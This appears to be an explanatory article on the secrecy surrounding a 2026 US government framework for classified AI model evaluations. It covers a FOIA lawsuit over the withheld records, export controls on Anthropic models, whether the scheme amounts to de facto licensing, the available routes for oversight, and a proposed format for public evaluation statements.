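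The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. In a statement, it pointed to Trump's new AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and to a report on risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. Some critics fear that officials could soften or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

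Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but such a change would be hard to detect because the informal arrangement may leave no record of who was allowed to edit a report. In weapons testing, Congress and the defense secretary receive the independent tester's report in identical wording, which protects against such changes. CAISSI could likewise send its reports to congressional committees and the White House at the same time.

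### The unreleased framework

The White House's AI framework describes how the government will handle vendors' models. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it was supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property during the government's early access, and to cover the "trusted partners" that get a model before the public does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft.

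When the White House announced on 3 August that it had met the 1 August deadline, reporters asked what the framework contained. An official answered that "just because things are unclassified" the administration was not going to "broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The next day, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would learn the details. It was unclear whether any allied government could become a trusted partner.

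Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often sues for government records, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). This law lets anyone request federal records, but agencies can withhold material under nine exemptions. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for a list of anything withheld, with reasons. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a federal court in Washington on 1 September, the group said it wanted the framework's text, the terms and names of participants, and the rules for granting access to models. It stressed that it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

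The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they contained little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, documents identifying trusted partners, records of the program's legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The same executive order created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

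The government answered in a letter on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and released none of them, although The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement reached in September. The index sent with the letter describes three groups of records, according to Bot Mutiny's summary in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

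| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another law), 5 (privileged government communications) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

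The government identified only one record on the program's legal authority, the draft order. The index contains no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Exemption 1 protects only records that the government has properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking loosely. An agency may also have classified the framework later, since the 2009 classification order allows this even after someone requests a record, provided a very senior official takes part. Or perhaps only some passages are classified, in which case the agency would normally have to release the rest, but the government said it could not separate any releasable parts.

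The classification claim also raises the question of whether the framework was already classified when officials went through it with industry staff on 4 August. If it was, everyone in those meetings needed a clearance. If it was not, the government later classified a document it had already shown to uncleared people outside the government.

Some of the remaining exemptions look stronger than others. Customer lists are a standard example of confidential business information, and the government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from such lists. The law cited under Exemption 3, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects technical information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. That protection does not obviously cover a framework written by officials. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, but generally not a policy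 the government has already adopted. The separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, but in 2013 a federal judge rejected it for an unclassified presidential directive on development aid, partly because officials had distributed the directive widely.

By early December 2026, no court had publicly ruled on these claims.

### The case for withholding

The government has good reasons for some of this secrecy. A vendor that knew the threshold could tune its model to score just below it and avoid review. Attackers could learn from a published result which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of equipment. Vendors also have to reveal unreleased products and customer names, and they might stop volunteering if competitors could read that information. Spies could use a list of trusted partners to find the company with the weakest security and steal access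 to a model from it.

These reasons don't apply equally to everything withheld. The threshold is the clearest case for secrecy, though Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the European Union publishes its criteria. One EU criterion is the amount of computing used in training, which a vendor can't easily reduce without weakening the model. But computing is only a rough guide to hacking ability, which a test score measures more directly.

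Publishing a result usually becomes less dangerous as manufacturers fix the weaknesses it reveals. Delaying publication until a set date or event is therefore justified more often than keeping the result secret permanently.

The argument for secrecy is weakest for the framework's procedures. Rules about who may handle a vendor's weights might help a thief if they listed particular buildings or systems. But the Defense Department publishes its general security requirements for cloud services that hold Secret information, and the White House could probably publish similar rules and put the sensitive details in an annex.

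### What outsiders cannot check

Protect Democracy argues that secret rules block the usual ways of holding officials accountable. When the terms are secret, Congress can't oversee them and courts can't identify the decisions to review. A company denied early access to a model won't know why, and the public can't tell whether a decision was based on security or favoritism. The Federation of American Scientists notes that agencies choose both trusted partners and covered models internally. The choice of partners matters commercially because a bank with early access to a strong model could find and fix its own weaknesses before a rival could.

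The group also has reasons to distrust this administration in particular. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic as retaliation against a company that limited the use of its technology. That history makes it harder to take officials on trust, though it does not show that anyone has misused the framework.

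To detect favoritism, someone would need to compare individual models' scores with the threshold and look for models that the government treated differently despite similar results. Publishing a few totals would not be enough. Suppose the government tests five models from each of two vendors and designates four of the first vendor's as covered, but only one of the second's. If both vendors' models were equally likely to be designated, chance alone would divide the five designations at least this unevenly about 21 percent of the time. The first vendor's models might also be better at hacking.

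Mistakes in classified evaluations are hard to see from outside. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption, as well as errors that more openness could have prevented. Outsiders might notice that a model judged harmless is good at hacking, but only after its release. They might never learn that an error had delayed a harmless model.

### Is it a licensing system?

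The order disclaims any licensing requirement. In October 2026, Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which argues that a licensing system exists in practice. Two events in June support the argument.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend them worldwide within 90 minutes. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. A reporter explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials were concerned users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mythos 5 returned first for trusted partners only, and the department lifted all the controls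 on 30 June. Technology leaders protested that the action had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI privately agreed with the government in late June to limit its newest models to partners that officials had vetted. According to Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

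A licensing rule normally bars a company from selling a product until an authority approves it. The order creates no such rule, and a vendor can legally skip the NSA's test. But a vendor deciding whether to volunteer knows that the same government shut down a competitor's products at very short notice. Both events happened before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of the government's power over vendors, not of how it applies the framework.

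The word "licensing" matters because an applicant for an ordinary license can usually read the criteria, get written reasons for a refusal, and appeal. If vendors feel unable to decline a voluntary test, they bear much of the burden of licensing without these protections. The administration could answer much of this criticism by publishing the criteria it can and letting vendors privately appeal results based on the rest.

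### Comparing the routes for oversight

Several institutions could examine a classified evaluation on the public's behalf, but they have very different powers.

| Route | What it can see | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified briefings, reports and annexes | Testimony and documents by subpoena; changes to law and funding | They depend heavily on what agencies volunteer |
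| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | Documents from contractors by subpoena, but not changes to a test | The president can remove them |
| GAO | Agency records, through cleared auditors | Many records, by suing if necessary, but not those on activities the president designates as foreign intelligence | An audit can take a year or more |
| Courts | Sworn explanations and, if the judge wishes, the records themselves | Release of records; an end to unlawful actions | Someone has to sue, and judges often defer to officials on national security |
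| Vendors' outside auditors | What the vendor's contract lets them see | Nothing from the government | The vendor pays them, and they need clearances to see secret tasks |

Members of Congress don't need security clearances to see classified results, but their staff do. A member who learns of a problem in a classified briefing can't simply announce it. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, while other committees oversee NIST and therefore CAISI, so a committee that sees only one center's results may not notice that they conflict with the other's.

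An inspector general can send staff into the agency to read the tasks, the answer key and the scores, and so could find errors and favoritism. The difficulty is keeping the inspector general independent. In early 2025 Trump removed inspectors general from at least 18 agencies, according to *Cantwell, Colleagues Call for Reinstatement of Inspectors General Illegally Fired* (2025), from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. That June, Senator Mark Warner's office (2025) announced that four senior Democrats had objected to changes at the inspector general's office for the intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence had dismissed its acting counsel and placed an adviser there who reported directly to her.

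The GAO works for Congress, so the White House can't dismiss its auditors. The GAO's review of the Patriot missile's record showed that it can check technical claims against secret evidence. Lawmakers have already asked it to examine staff cuts at CISA, one of the agencies the order made responsible for the AI test. They wrote that CISA had lost nearly a third of its workforce, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA cuts*. Congress could also ask the GAO to check a random sample of the secret tasks.

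Courts are better at forcing the release of documents than at judging tests. In *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), a case about intelligence records, the main question was whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling. A judge could order the release of the AI framework without considering whether the NSA's answer keys were correct. Requests can also take a long time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog of FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year, and an average of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department. Protect Democracy points out that vendors release new models every few weeks or months, so an answer about one model may arrive after several others have gone through review.

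Outside auditors are the newest reporting route. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may let companies set up their own body for safety and security standards, so the industry might also write some of the rules. The auditors could confirm that a vendor supplied the right model and made the repairs it promised, but they could not tell whether the government's test was sound.

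An inspector general or the GAO is best placed to look for faults in a secret test, and a congressional committee to make the agency correct them. Their work is useful to the public only if someone publishes a finding.

### A model public statement

An agency can publish much about a classified evaluation without revealing the tasks. It should publish the same form for every vendor, even when the result is embarrassing. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a missing form meant a secret result, a bad one or no test at all.

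Publishing both the verdict and the score can reveal the threshold. If an agency announced that a model scoring 58 percent was not covered and one scoring 61 percent was, readers would know that the threshold lay between those scores. The agency can instead withhold the score and report whether its margin of error was entirely above the threshold, entirely below it, or on both sides of it. If the agency also publishes the number of tasks, readers can work out roughly how precise the test was.

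The table gives example wording for an imaginary model. A classification official would have to approve each entry. An agency could leave out an entry that revealed too much, as long as it disclosed the omission.

| Entry | Example wording | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and authority | "On 14 May the director of the NSA designated Model A, version 2.1, a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409." | The threshold |
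| Certainty | "The whole 95 percent margin of error was above the threshold." | The score |
| Subject | "We tested the model's ability to break into simulated computer networks. We did not test biological or nuclear knowledge." | The networks and their weaknesses |
| Model and settings | "The vendor supplied the model on 20 April with its safeguards off. The public version has them on." | The vendor's weights and proprietary code |
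| Size of the test | "The model attempted 200 tasks once each, with up to 24 hours per task and no internet access." | The tasks |
| Checks | "A second cleared team solved every task without the answer key. It found nine wrong answers in the key, which we corrected before scoring." | The answers |
| Protection against later changes | "On 2 April we published a hash of the tasks, answer key, scoring rules and threshold. The inspector general has confirmed that we used them unchanged after that date." | The contents of the file |
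| Known problems | "A software fault stopped 11 runs. We repeated them all." | Details that would identify a task |
| Feedback and repair | "We described three types of failure to the vendor. It has repaired two. We could not describe a fourth type." | The failing prompts and responses |
| Disagreement | "The vendor believes that 24 hours per task was unrealistically long. Its full objection is in the classified annex." | Any classified part of the objection |
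| Oversight | "The congressional intelligence committees have the score, the threshold and the results by task." | The annex |
| Review and expiry | "This result expires on 14 November or when the vendor releases a new version. We will reconsider what we have withheld on the same date." | Anything that would still do harm if released |
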